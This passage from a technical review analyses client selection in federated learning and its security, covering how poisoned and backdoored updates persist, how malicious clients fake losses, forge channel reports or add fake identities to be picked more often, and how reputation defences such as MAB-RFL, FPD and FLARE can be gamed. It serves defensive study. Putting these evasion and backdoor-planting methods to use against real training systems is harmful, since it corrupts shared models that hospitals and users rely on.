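The denominator reflects how much of the earlier poison is still there when the next attack comes, and the numerator how much of the total honest clients remove before release. With $p = 1$ and $a = 0.1$:

| Rounds from one attack to the next | Error right after an attack | 10 honest rounds later | 30 honest rounds later | Average while attacks continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
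| 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Under a reuse policy, an attacker in the favoured group can take part in every round up to release, which is the worst case in the table. If the group contains no attacker, honest rounds continue to the end and old poison of this kind disappears. A rotation policy makes both extremes less likely. Halving an attacker's turns halves the average error, but the error right after an attack is at least $p$ however rarely the attacker takes part, so rotation offers little protection to a model released at that point.

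When attackers work together, what matters is the gap between rounds that include any of them, not the gap between one client's turns. In a shuffled pass through Tolpegin's 50 clients, the five malicious clients each appear once in ten rounds, but together they affect about four of those rounds. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, a round of 6,500 phones would include six or seven attackers on average, and almost every round would have at least one. Recovery would then depend on honest clients outweighing attackers within each round.

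The calculation uses fixed strengths for the two sides, but Wei and colleagues found that honest updates shrink towards zero as the model converges, while poisoned updates stay about the same size. Attackers therefore have more relative influence late in training, which fits the stronger effect of late attacks.

Tolpegin's setup also made the damage easy to repair, because the data were spread evenly and every honest client could be expected to have correctly labelled images of the attacked class. If only a few hospitals have examples of a rare disease, a round without any of them may do little to repair the model's diagnosis of it. Rotation would bring those hospitals back regularly, whereas a reuse policy might leave them out. Tolpegin and colleagues didn't test this situation.

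Their server also used plain averaging, which lets every poisoned update through. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) varied the start of a backdoor attack under three robust aggregation rules. Whether the attack began in round 0, 30 or 60, accuracy stayed at 89 to 90% and the backdoor worked about 10% of the time. But under Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates where Krum keeps one, the share of honest clients flagged as malicious rose from 7% to 26% as the attack started later. The paper attributes this to the attackers having more time to blend in. Part of the rise probably also comes from the rule keeping only 13 of 20 updates in every round, which meant discarding seven harmless ones each round before the attack began.

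### When the server picks attackers more often

In another experiment, Tolpegin and colleagues made malicious clients more likely to be selected from round 75 onwards. An availability parameter $\alpha$ set the probability that each place in the cohort went to a malicious client, as long as any were left to select. They tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.9.

With five malicious clients among 50 and $\alpha = 0.6$, each malicious client takes part in 60% of rounds and each honest one in 4.4%, so a malicious client takes part 13.5 times as often. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it takes part 81 times as often.

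When at least 10% of clients were malicious, they did more harm on both datasets if they were available more often, and recall could fall by more than 20 points. These figures are averages over the last 125 rounds, so they don't depend on which clients were picked in the final round. When fewer than 10% were malicious, their availability made little difference. Two malicious clients, for example, can fill at most two of the five places in a round, however often the server picks them. A cohort much larger than the number of attackers therefore limits what they gain from being picked often.

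The experiment can't separate the effect of attackers taking part more often from the effect of their controlling the cohort. At $\alpha = 0.6$, attackers have a majority in 68% of rounds, compared with 0.5% under random selection. Tolpegin and colleagues didn't test a smaller advantage, such as two or three to one, so their results don't show how much harm a mild bias in a selection score would do.

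### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Label flipping fades because honest clients train on correct examples of the same class. Backdoors can affect inputs that honest clients rarely have, so honest training corrects them less. But early backdoors still needed frequent attacks. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on data from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. The attackers wanted it to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. An attacker took part in every round in some runs and in every tenth round in others, which corresponds to malicious shares of 3.3% and 0.33% of clients. The backdoor worked less well when the share was below 1%. Honest clients in these runs had correctly labelled copies of the targeted digits, so they could repair the model.

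Newer attacks depend less on how often attackers take part. *Venomancer* (2024) tested a backdoor with attacks every 1, 2, 5 or 10 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with attacks in every round and 96.5% with attacks in every tenth round. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 96.6% and 91.0%.

Backdoors have also become more durable. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), attackers took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random because a server seldom selects the same attacker many times in a row. After the attacks ended, an ordinary backdoor worked 25% of the time on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, while one designed to withstand later updates from honest clients worked about 65% of the time.

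Two attacks from 2025 last much longer. In *SPA*, three malicious clients were active for 100 rounds, and with no defence their backdoor still worked over 90% of the time more than 900 rounds later. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* removed all malicious clients after round 400. Its backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 rounds, while older types of backdoor gradually faded.

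A backdoor can last longer when the attacker poisons less often. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) had four organisations, one of them malicious, train a model to detect crimes in surveillance video. All four took part in every round. At its peak, the backdoor worked 77.1% of the time with continuous poisoning and 56.7% with intermittent poisoning. In one configuration, however, its success rate took 53 rounds after the attack to settle below 25% with continuous poisoning, and 250 with intermittent poisoning. The attacker chose the gaps in this experiment, but if gaps imposed by a server have the same effect, rotating clients could weaken a backdoor without making it fade sooner.

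Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, warn that different experimental settings and implementation errors prevent fair comparisons between published backdoor results, so the round counts above are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks. They still show that running honest rounds before release no longer reliably removes a backdoor.

If a backdoor survives for hundreds of rounds, whether an attacker ever gets enough turns to plant it matters more than how often the attacker returns. Rotation gives each client few turns, but every malicious client eventually gets some. A small group of reused clients may contain no attackers if the server chose it well. *FedTrident* (2026) points out that removing an attacker later doesn't undo the damage, because the client's past updates still influence the model. It proposes subtracting those updates and correcting the later rounds that built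 on them. This requires the server to store clients' past updates, and the corrections are smaller if it finds the attacker early.

### Participation rate and relative selection frequency

One result seems to contradict all this. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) varied the participation rate (the fraction of all clients that the server selects per round) from 0.01 to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate had almost no effect on how well their attack or older ones worked.

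The participation rate applies to honest and malicious clients alike. Xie and colleagues used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. At a rate of 0.01, the server draws about 14 clients, of which 2.4 are fake on average. At a rate of 1, it uses all 1,440, and the fake share is still 16.7%. Tolpegin's availability parameter, by contrast, does change the attackers' share. In Maric and Abbas's formula, multiplying every client's chance of taking part by the same factor doesn't change the expected share of attackers, because only the ratio between malicious and honest clients' chances matters. With five malicious clients among 50, the 13.5-to-1 advantage at $\alpha = 0.6$ raises their share from 10% to 60%. Inviting more clients at random doesn't change that ratio, but a selection score can.

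Small cohorts make a malicious majority more likely. But with 14 clients per round and 16.7% of clients fake, it happens in fewer than one round in a thousand, so it would have had little influence on these results.

Xie and colleagues' attack doesn't need a majority of attackers, because its effect builds up over many rounds. They found that older attacks often pushed a weight in opposite directions from one round to the next, so much of the damage cancelled out. Their fake clients push each weight in the same direction every round. A hundred pushes of size 1 in independent random directions typically move a weight by about 10, while a hundred in the same direction move it by 100. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, their attack raised the error rate from 15.4% to 85.4%, while the best of seven older attacks raised it to 28.3%.

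*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) varied the participation rate and the frequency of attacks in a form of federated learning where clients send rankings of a network's connections instead of weights. By default, the server drew 25 of 1,000 clients per round for 500 rounds, and 20% of all clients were malicious. On handwritten digits, changing the participation rate from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference. But the model lost 55.8% of its accuracy when the attackers poisoned every round, and only 15.3% when they poisoned 20% of the rounds.

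## How can a malicious client get itself chosen more often?

Attackers do more damage when they take part more often than other clients, and they can do so if they can influence the selection score. Most scores depend on something the client reports or sends. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes clients that exaggerate their computing power, bandwidth or data to get selected. Some of these clients only want a copy of the model or a reward for taking part, and may train on a small dataset while claiming a large one.

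How hard the deception is depends on what the server uses as its score:

| Basis of the score | What a dishonest client would have to fake | Can the server check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the client's data | A number | Not without the data |
| Match with a target mix of labels | A number | Not without the label counts |
| Connection quality | A measurement | Partly, by comparing it with other measurements |
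| Speed | A prompt reply, which takes fast hardware | Yes, by timing the client |
| Closeness to the global model | The update itself | Yes, but a small update can still do harm |
| Past conduct | Good behaviour for a while | Only if it can recognise harmful updates |

The method in the last row is the slowest. Attackers can earn trust by sending well-trained updates in early rounds, as *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) points out, and the server then keeps selecting those attackers.

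### False reports of loss

In Power-of-Choice, proposed by Cho and colleagues, each candidate computes its own loss and sends it to the server. A client that always claims the highest loss trains whenever the server draws it as a candidate, so the number of candidates $d$ limits how much it gains by lying. The figures below are calculations for 100 clients with equal amounts of data, with three clients training per round. Ten of the 100 are malicious and always claim the highest losses.

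| Selection | Malicious clients' share of turns | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 2.6% |
| Power-of-Choice, $d = 6$ | 20% | 11% |
| Power-of-Choice, $d = 50$ | 98% | 99% |

With six candidates, lying doubles the attackers' share. With 50 candidates, a typical round includes about five attackers, and three are enough to fill the cohort. Cho and colleagues used $d = 50$ in the variant that relies on each client's last reported loss.

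A client could also exaggerate how much data it holds. Because the server draws candidates in proportion to data size, the client would become a candidate more often, and federated averaging would then give its update more weight.

### Why wrong labels keep the loss high

If the server favors clients with high loss, an honest client usually becomes less likely to be chosen after it takes part, because its loss falls. A client with wrong labels stays likely to be chosen, because its loss stays high while the other clients train the model on the right labels.

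Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct class probability $q$. The loss is $-\ln q$ on a correctly labelled example and $-\ln(1-q)$ on one whose label has been swapped.

| $q$ | Loss with correct labels | Loss with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (untrained model) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

As the model improves, a server that selects clients with high loss becomes more likely to choose one with mislabelled data. A neural network can eventually memorise the wrong labels, which lowers the loss on them, but by then the model has learned the errors. A client that lies about its loss can keep the reported value as high as it likes.

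High loss also makes clients with rare data worth selecting. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *FedPCA* that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels have similar losses, and that either can rank higher, depending on how rare the data are and how many labels are wrong. In their tests on a dataset of brain scans, methods that give high-loss clients more weight when the server combines updates did worse than plain federated averaging once some clients had wrong labels. Adding a defence against label errors reduced the weight of the mislabelled clients, but also that of clients with rare data.

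Their remedy is a second number, computed without the labels, that measures how far apart the model places a client's examples when it sorts them into groups. In the invented table from the first section, hospital C has scans of a rare disease and hospital D has mislabelled scans, and both have high losses. The model would probably separate C's unfamiliar scans poorly, which would explain C's high loss. If it separates D's scans well and D's loss is still high, D's labels are probably wrong. This can identify honest mistakes, but clients compute both numbers themselves, so a malicious client could report a pair that looks like rare data.

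### Noisy images in a population of 30

Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, tested what Oort does when some clients have bad data. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, selecting ten per round, and added heavy random noise to all the images of six clients. Labels were spread fairly evenly across clients. They used only the loss-based part of Oort's score, without the speed part.

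Oort kept choosing the six noisy clients, and accuracy suffered. Random selection didn't favour them, but a random cohort of ten still contains two of them on average, and 93% of cohorts contain at least one. Wilhelm and colleagues report that the noisy clients disrupted convergence under random selection too.

In a probing round added at the start, every client measures the size of its gradients. The server then excludes every client whose result is less than half the largest. With this filter, training converged faster and more steadily and reached higher final accuracy under both Oort and random selection, with larger gains under Oort.

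The filter works by removing clients with small gradients, which is odd because large losses usually come with large gradients. The noisy clients must have had small gradients at the start and high losses later, so the filter may not work on other kinds of bad data. An untrained model fits wrong labels about as well as right ones, so a probe this early would probably miss flipped labels.

This was noise and not an attack, since the six clients followed the rules and reported their true losses. A malicious client could also report a false gradient size. Because the threshold depends on the largest value, one client that claimed more than twice the highest honest value would exclude every honest client.

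### Oort's safeguards and its own tests

Lai and colleagues foresaw that noisy data would raise a client's loss and that some clients might report a high loss on purpose. The random draw from high-utility clients and the limit of ten turns, described earlier, guard against both problems. The server also clips each client's utility at an upper limit, for example the value that 95% of clients don't exceed. If that value is 12, a reported utility of a million counts as 12.

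The Oort paper tests its method on OpenImage, a collection of photographs spread over 14,477 clients, with 100 updates per round. In one test, some clients had wrong labels on all their images, and in another, every client had wrong labels on some of its images. Oort did better than random selection at every level of corruption. It also did better with random noise added to the clients' utilities, even when the noise's standard deviation was five times the average utility.

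None of these tests included clients that lied about their losses, but we can estimate how the safeguards would affect one. By round 100, about 4,000 clients have had a first turn. Clipping gives the top 5% of them, 200 clients, the same utility, and they compete for 80 places. Leaving aside speed and the bonus for absence, clipping would stop a client that always claims a huge loss from scoring higher than the rest of this group, but the client would still have up to a 40% chance of being in the next cohort, compared with 0.7% under random selection.

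The limit on turns restricts an attacker more. At that rate, the client would use up its ten turns in about 25 rounds. Under random selection, a client takes part 3.5 times on average in 500 rounds, so lying would roughly triple an attacker's turns over the whole run. But most of those turns would come close together, which may be enough to plant a durable backdoor.

The limit of ten turns per client suits a population of 14,477 because it allows 144,770 turns in total, enough for more than 1,400 rounds of 100 clients. With 30 clients, it allows only 300 turns, enough for 30 rounds of ten. After that, the server has no clients left to reuse. The documentation for Plato, a federated learning framework that includes a version of Oort, warns that the method may not work correctly when the server selects a large share of clients per round, such as two in five. Wilhelm and colleagues selected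 one in three in their experiment.

Raising the limit wouldn't help much. In 100 rounds with ten of 30 clients, each client takes part 33 times on average. A limit of three times the average, roughly what Oort has in a 500-round run on OpenImage, would be 100 turns, which would let a client take part in every round. So in a small population, a server can't both keep enough clients for a long run and restrict a bad client as tightly as Oort does in a large one. Wilhelm and colleagues add that even with the limit on, Oort favours corrupted clients until they reach it.

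The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the experiments differ in more than population size. Lai and colleagues used the full score, which includes speed, a factor unrelated to whether a client's labels are correct. They also corrupted labels, while Wilhelm and colleagues corrupted images.

### False matches and small updates

Düsing and Cimiano's method adds up to five clients to a random ten to bring the cohort's labels closer to a target mix. It relies on distances that clients report themselves, and Düsing and Cimiano acknowledge that malicious clients could report minimal distances to be selected often. The server can't catch them by checking their label counts, because it uses secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum over all clients. Five cooperating attackers in a population of 100 could take part in every round and make up a third of each cohort of 15, compared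 with 5% under random selection. Because the other ten places are filled at random, the attackers' share could exceed a third only if there were more of them.

Düsing and Cimiano plan to replace the self-reported distance with a procedure that the server runs. Other recent methods still rely on what clients report. *FedLECC* (2026) groups clients by the label mix they report, prioritizes the groups with the highest average loss, and then chooses clients within each group by loss.

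If the server scores clients on their updates instead of a separate report, an attacker who wants a high score is limited in what it can send. In their 2022 survey, Németh and colleagues discuss a rule that selects the clients whose updates change the model least. Under this rule, an attacker who planted a backdoor in very small steps would score better than honest clients. Each update would also do less harm, so the attacker would need more turns, but it would get them because of its high score. Rules that select the clients whose models differ most from the global one don't limit the attacker in this way, since a harmful update is often unusual anyway.

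Tsai and colleagues say the server should score clients itself, by testing their models on its own data, partly because clients could manipulate their reports. In *FedTrans* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), the server also estimates how useful each client is, using a small amount of extra data. With noisy clients, using these estimates to select clients raised accuracy by up to 7.8%. A client has to return an accurate model to score well on such a test, which rules out crude sabotage. A backdoored model can still pass because it does well on ordinary examples.

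### Forged channel reports

The most direct experiment on manipulated selection, in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024), involves a base station that exchanges data wirelessly with several devices at once. To keep their signals apart, the base station needs measurements of how each signal changes as it travels through the air. The devices take these measurements and report them unencrypted. The server then selects the combination of clients with the highest expected total transmission rate and little interference.

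The AirTrojan attack has two forms. In one, the attacker forges a report that makes its own connection look better than a particular honest client's, and the server drops that client. In the other, the forged report makes higher-ranked clients look worse, so an accomplice moves up without lying about its own connection. The simulations of both forms used 100 candidates.

The first form succeeded in every one of 10,000 simulated selections, even when the attacker ranked last. The success of the second depended on where the accomplice started. With ten places available, the results were:

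| Accomplice's original rank | Accomplice wins a place |
|---|---|
| 20th | 100% |
| 40th | 79.7% |
| 60th | 63.7% |
| 80th | 11.0% |
| 100th | 0.7% |

Lyu and colleagues then combined AirTrojan with existing poisoning attacks. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with two attackers. The attackers try to lower the model's accuracy in the first two rows and to plant a backdoor in the last two.

| | Attackers in every round | Honest channel reports | Victims pushed out | Accomplices moved up |
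|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trimmed mean | 10% | 51% | 17% | 9% |
| Accuracy, median | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Backdoor success, plain average | 86% | 10% | 86% | 86% |
| Backdoor success, median | 85% | 9% | 85% | 85% |

With honest channel reports, the attackers had to wait their turn to be selected, and both attacks largely failed. With forged reports, they did about as much damage as attackers who took part in every round. The median protected accuracy in all four cases, but neither it nor the other five robust rules tested did anything against the backdoor. A defence applied after selection may therefore depend on the server rarely selecting attackers.

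Some newer backdoors, such as the one in *Venomancer*, work even when attackers take part only occasionally, so not every attacker needs to manipulate selection to this extent. The AirTrojan results are also limited to simulated radio channels and clients with similar data.

Lyu and colleagues suggest encrypting the channel reports or checking them for consistency, but they didn't test either. Encryption would make it harder to target a particular victim, since the attacker uses the other clients' reports to design its own report. Encryption wouldn't stop a client from lying about its own connection.

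### Random selection and fake clients

Uniform random selection doesn't use scores that an attacker could fake. An attacker's expected share of turns equals its share of available clients, so it gets more turns by controlling more clients or keeping them online longer. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) studied an attacker who adds fake clients to the population. Each fake client sends an exaggerated update that pulls the shared model towards a bad model chosen in advance. Accuracy dropped significantly, even when the server used established robust aggregation rules or limited the size of updates. Mozaffari and colleagues consider this one of the simpler attacks because the attacker needs very little knowledge and doesn't have to take over any real device.

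Under random selection, an attacker's share of the turns depends on how many clients it controls. In the earlier calculation with $d = 50$, ten clients that lied about their losses took 98% of the turns. To get the same share under random selection, an attacker facing 90 honest clients would need 4,410 fake ones.

Fake clients can also undermine a reuse policy. Oort's limit of ten turns applies to each client separately, so an attacker who returns under a new name gets another ten, and the server reserves places for clients it hasn't tried. Li and colleagues note that systems that let clients join and leave freely are especially vulnerable to attackers with several identities. A group of 20 hospitals can check who each new member is, but a server that can't tell one phone from another can't enforce a limit on turns without some other proof that each client is a separate, genuine device.

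## Can past behaviour separate malicious clients from honest ones?

A server that receives updates from the same clients many times can learn which of them send harmful ones. This is the main security argument for a reuse policy. The server can evaluate the updates themselves, so it doesn't have to rely on what clients report about their losses or connections.

*Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the benefit of selecting honest clients with an experiment on 50 clients, 15 of them malicious. In one run, the server drew ten clients at random each round and discarded every malicious update. In another, it drew ten honest clients each round. Both models learned only from honest updates, but the first learned more slowly and ended up about 5% less accurate because malicious clients took an average of three of the ten places each round.

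The server in this illustration could identify the malicious clients, so it could also have drawn 14 or 15 clients at random and discarded the bad updates, leaving about ten honest ones. With perfect detection, a record of past behaviour mainly reduces communication. It adds protection only when some harmful updates get past the server's checks.

### MAB-RFL

In MAB-RFL, the method that Wan and colleagues propose, the server has to find out for itself who is malicious. Like Oort, it treats selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, but the reward is a clean verdict instead of a high utility. The server keeps two counts for each client $k$, the benign verdicts $B_k$ and the malicious verdicts $M_k$, and both start at 1. A round works like this:

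1. For every client, the server draws a number $p_k$ from the distribution $\text{Beta}(B_k, M_k)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $B_k/(B_k+M_k)$. It then includes the client with probability $p_k$.
2. The chosen clients train. The server looks for updates that are suspiciously alike and rejects the largest such group.
3. The server looks for outliers among the remaining updates and rejects those too.
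4. $M_k$ rises by 1 for each rejected client and $B_k$ by 1 for each accepted one. The server scales the accepted updates to equal length and averages them.

Here is how one client's record might develop:

| Round | Event | $B_k$ | $M_k$ | Chance of taking part next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Benign verdict | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Benign verdict | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | Sits out | 3 | 1 | 75% |
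| 4 | Malicious verdict | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | Malicious verdict | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | Malicious verdict | 3 | 4 | 43% |

Rarely chosen clients still get a chance because no client's selection probability ever reaches zero. An attacker that the server catches every time still takes part in about 12 of the first 100 rounds, while an honest client with a clean record takes part in about 95. Wan and colleagues say that rarely chosen clients get a chance because their Beta distribution is wide and sometimes produces a large $p_k$. But it also produces small values, and since the server includes the client with probability $p_k$, the overall chance is exactly the distribution's mean. The width would matter only if the server picked the clients with the highest draws.

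The similarity test targets attackers who work together. They often send identical updates so that they look like a consensus, whereas honest updates usually point in quite different directions, even with IID data. In round $t$, the server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is at least

$$\max\left(c_{\max}\, e^{(1-t)/20},\; c_{\min}\right)$$

and rejects the largest linked group. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this threshold fell from 0.3 in the first round to 0.1 by round 23.

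To find lone attackers, the server adds a fraction of each client's earlier updates to its current one, which evens out random variation. It then reduces the results to their main features and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters' average directions are similar enough, the server keeps both. Otherwise, it rejects the smaller one.

Wan and colleagues tested MAB-RFL with 50 clients over 100 rounds, on data in which about half of each client's examples came from one class. They used three attacks, the simplest of which is label flipping. In "little is enough" (LIE), attackers shift the average honest update by an amount small enough to look like normal variation. In AGRT, attackers calculate the most damaging update against a known aggregation rule, here Krum. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for MAB-RFL, the median, and DnC, a method that removes outliers along the direction in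 which updates vary most.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Median | DnC | MAB-RFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Label flipping | 20% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| Label flipping | 48% | 46.4% | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| LIE | 20% | 62.9% | 72.2% | 75.7% |
| LIE | 48% | 10.0% | 40.6% | 73.7% |
| AGRT | 20% | 62.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| AGRT | 48% | 10.0% | 60.4% | 67.9% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Krum, FABA and centered clipping, the other three defences in the comparison, also fell to 10% under both AGRT and LIE when 48% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, MAB-RFL's accuracy under AGRT was 67 to 68% once attackers made up 40% or more of clients. This is about nine points below its accuracy without an attack, although the paper states that the attacks had no impact on MAB-RFL on this dataset.

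To get past the similarity test, Wan and colleagues had half of the AGRT attackers copy an honest client's update. The copies and the original can then form the largest group of similar updates, so the server rejects that group, adds a malicious verdict to the honest client's record, and accepts the other half's poisoned updates.

If 48% of clients are attackers and every client has a 50% chance of being selected, attackers have a 34% chance of outnumbering honest clients in the first round. The outlier test would then tend to reject honest clients and lower their chances of being selected again. The similarity test still works in that case if the attackers send identical updates, which may be why MAB-RFL held up so well against LIE.

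### Earning trust before attacking

All the attackers in these experiments misbehaved from the start. A year later, most of the same researchers argued in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that MAB-RFL uses only a client's overall record, so attackers can earn trust first and misbehave later.

FPD, a new method, keeps two records of the server's verdicts on each client, the second covering only the last ten rounds in which that client took part. The server picks the record with the lower share of benign verdicts and draws from a Beta distribution whose parameters are that record's counts of benign and malicious verdicts, each plus 1. Every client takes part in the first ten rounds to give the server an initial history.

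Suppose a client earns 50 benign verdicts and then attacks in every turn, and the server catches each attack. Its chances of taking part in the next round would be:

| Attacks caught | Overall record only | Worse of the two records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 96% | 83% |
| 5 | 89% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 8% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |

The server needs 50 malicious verdicts to bring the client back to even odds if it uses the overall record alone, but only five if it uses the ten-turn record. However, because the recent record holds only ten turns, the client's chance of being selected never falls below 8%. Under MAB-RFL, that chance keeps falling for an attacker that has never behaved well.

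However, this remedy answers only part of the objection. The second record helps most when the server catches some attacks and misses others. When the server catches an attack, it discards the update, so the attacker gains little from being chosen. If it misses every attack, neither record shows them and the attacker keeps its place. If the server catches half of the attacks, the client in this example would get about 39 poisoned updates accepted in the next 100 rounds when judged by its overall record, and about 25 when judged by the worse of its two records. Even 25 may be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

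FPD's experiments didn't include attackers who behave well at first. They measured how much selection contributes to the defence, which also includes two tests for malicious updates and a step that cleans up slightly distorted ones. With 30% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, removing the selection rule lowered accuracy by 0.6 points under LIE and by 3.4 points under sign flipping, where attackers reverse their updates. Removing the outlier test lowered it by 10.5 points under label flipping. So when attackers misbehave constantly, most of the protection comes from judging each round's updates, and the record of past behaviour adds a little.

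### FLARE

Newer reputation systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score. In Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, the server scores each client on three things:

$$r_1 \leftarrow 0.7\, r_1 + 0.3 \cos(\Delta, \bar\Delta), \qquad r_2 = \min\left(1,\, e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}\right), \qquad r_3 = 0.7\,p + \frac{0.3}{1+\sigma}$$

A client's reputation is a weighted average of three scores. The first is high if the client's update points in the same direction as the average of its past updates. The second falls as the update's distance from the rest of the cohort grows beyond 2.5. The third is higher for clients that participate often and have steady response times. The weights shift towards whichever scores currently separate clients best.

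The server gives full weight to clients whose reputation is above a threshold, partial weight to those between half the threshold and the threshold, and no weight to those below half. With a threshold of 0.6, a client at 0.45 would get a weight of 0.75, and one at 0.25 would get none. The threshold starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls as the share of suspicious clients grows. If 30% of a cohort looks suspicious, for example, the threshold drops by 0.15. This drop is meant to keep the server from rejecting too many updates during an attack, but it also lets attackers lower the threshold by triggering many alarms.

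In Younesi and colleagues' scheme, a client's reputation rises by 0.05 after a round in which it behaves well and falls by 0.15 after one in which it doesn't. By these steps alone, three good rounds make up for one attack, although the researchers argue that attackers can't gain by alternating between good behaviour and attacks because they lose more than they earn back. Over ten rounds, a client that attacks in 30% of them, as in their experiments, loses 0.10, while one that attacks in 20% gains 0.10 even if the server catches every attack.

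The FLARE experiments used 100 clients and drew ten per round at random from those with sufficient reputation. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.0% against alternating attackers and 88.6% against attackers who always sent random noise. Without the asymmetric reputation steps, accuracy against alternating attackers fell to 80.2%. Removing the random noise that protects clients' privacy also lowered it, to 82.9%, which is strange because such noise normally reduces accuracy. This makes the measured contributions of single components hard to trust fully.

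FLARE did much worse against attackers who imitate honest statistics. Under one such attack, a version of LIE, its average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.85, compared with 1.49 without an attack. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. On MNIST, an easier digit-recognition task, the loss rose only from 0.14 to 0.29.

Younesi and colleagues also compared FLARE with RepuNet, another reputation system from 2025, and six other methods. They report that on MNIST, FLARE's F1 score for detecting malicious clients was roughly 15 to 30% higher than that of the strongest alternatives. FLARE also handled imitation better on MNIST than on the other datasets, so this comparison doesn't show how it ranks on harder tasks.

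### Favouring useful clients when messages go missing

A record of clients' past behaviour can also help against an attacker who controls no clients. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker on the network who blocks certain clients' updates. If only a few clients hold data on a class, blocking them can severely reduce the model's accuracy on that class.

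To find these clients, the attacker observes who takes part and how the model's loss on the class changes. The server can defend itself with the same calculation. For client $j$ in round $t$, it computes

$$L_t^j = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t^j, D^*)$$

where $D^*$ is a set of examples of the class, $f_{t-1}$ the previous global model and $f_t^j$ the client's new model. The server averages these improvements over the client's turns and doubles the selection probability of the clients with the highest averages. If 15 of 60 clients hold the class and the server identifies all of them, their share of the places rises from 25% to 50%.

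Severi and colleagues tested this on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. They used 60 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and 15 of the 60 held articles from the attacked category. The attacker blocked five clients. In the second row, the attacker also added five clients that sent poisoned updates at ten times their normal size. Without an attack, accuracy on the category was 87%.

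| Attack | No defence | Clipping | Favouring useful clients | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked updates | 17% | | 96% | |
| Blocked and poisoned updates | 0% | 0% | 3% | 94% |

Defending against the combined attack requires both selection, which counters the blocking, and clipping, which counters the oversized updates. The 96% accuracy is higher than the accuracy without any attack, so part of the gain comes from giving more turns to clients that hold an underrepresented category. On handwritten digits, with nine clients holding the attacked class, blocking lowered accuracy on that class from 92% to 25%, and the defence restored it only to 76%.

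The defence works only if the server knows which class to protect and has examples of it. Overall accuracy is a weak sign of an attack, since on DBPedia it fell only from 96% to 91% under blocking. Severi and colleagues didn't test clients that earn a high score and then turn malicious. Such a client would gain less than under MAB-RFL, because the defence would only double its chance of taking part in each round, from about 17% to 33%, while a trusted client in MAB-RFL has a chance of more than 90%.

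### Too few observations

All these records depend on observing the same client repeatedly. With 100 clients and ten per round, Severi and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 46 rounds to select every client at least once. In their DBPedia runs, a server that received individual updates could identify all 15 holders of the category within 20 rounds. With only the sum of each round's updates, as under secure aggregation, it had identified about 12 after 70 rounds. Favouring those clients still raised accuracy from 32% to 96% under blocking. However, MAB-RFL and FLARE can't work from sums because they evaluate each update separately.

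How well past behaviour separates malicious clients from honest ones depends on how many turns each client has had. Suppose, for example, that 10% of clients are malicious, and that a test flags 80% of malicious updates and 10% of honest ones, independently each time. Suppose also that the server excludes every client flagged in at least half of its turns.

| Turns per client | Malicious clients excluded | Honest clients excluded | Honest share of those excluded |
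|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 90% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 20 | 99.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

In 500 rounds of Oort's largest photograph experiment, random selection gave each client about three turns. In the earlier example of a million phones, each phone averages 20 turns, but a server without client identifiers can't tell which turns came from the same phone. Rotation in a large population therefore keeps the server near the top of this table. By contrast, 20 hospitals that each take part every fourth round would reach 20 turns each after 80 rounds.

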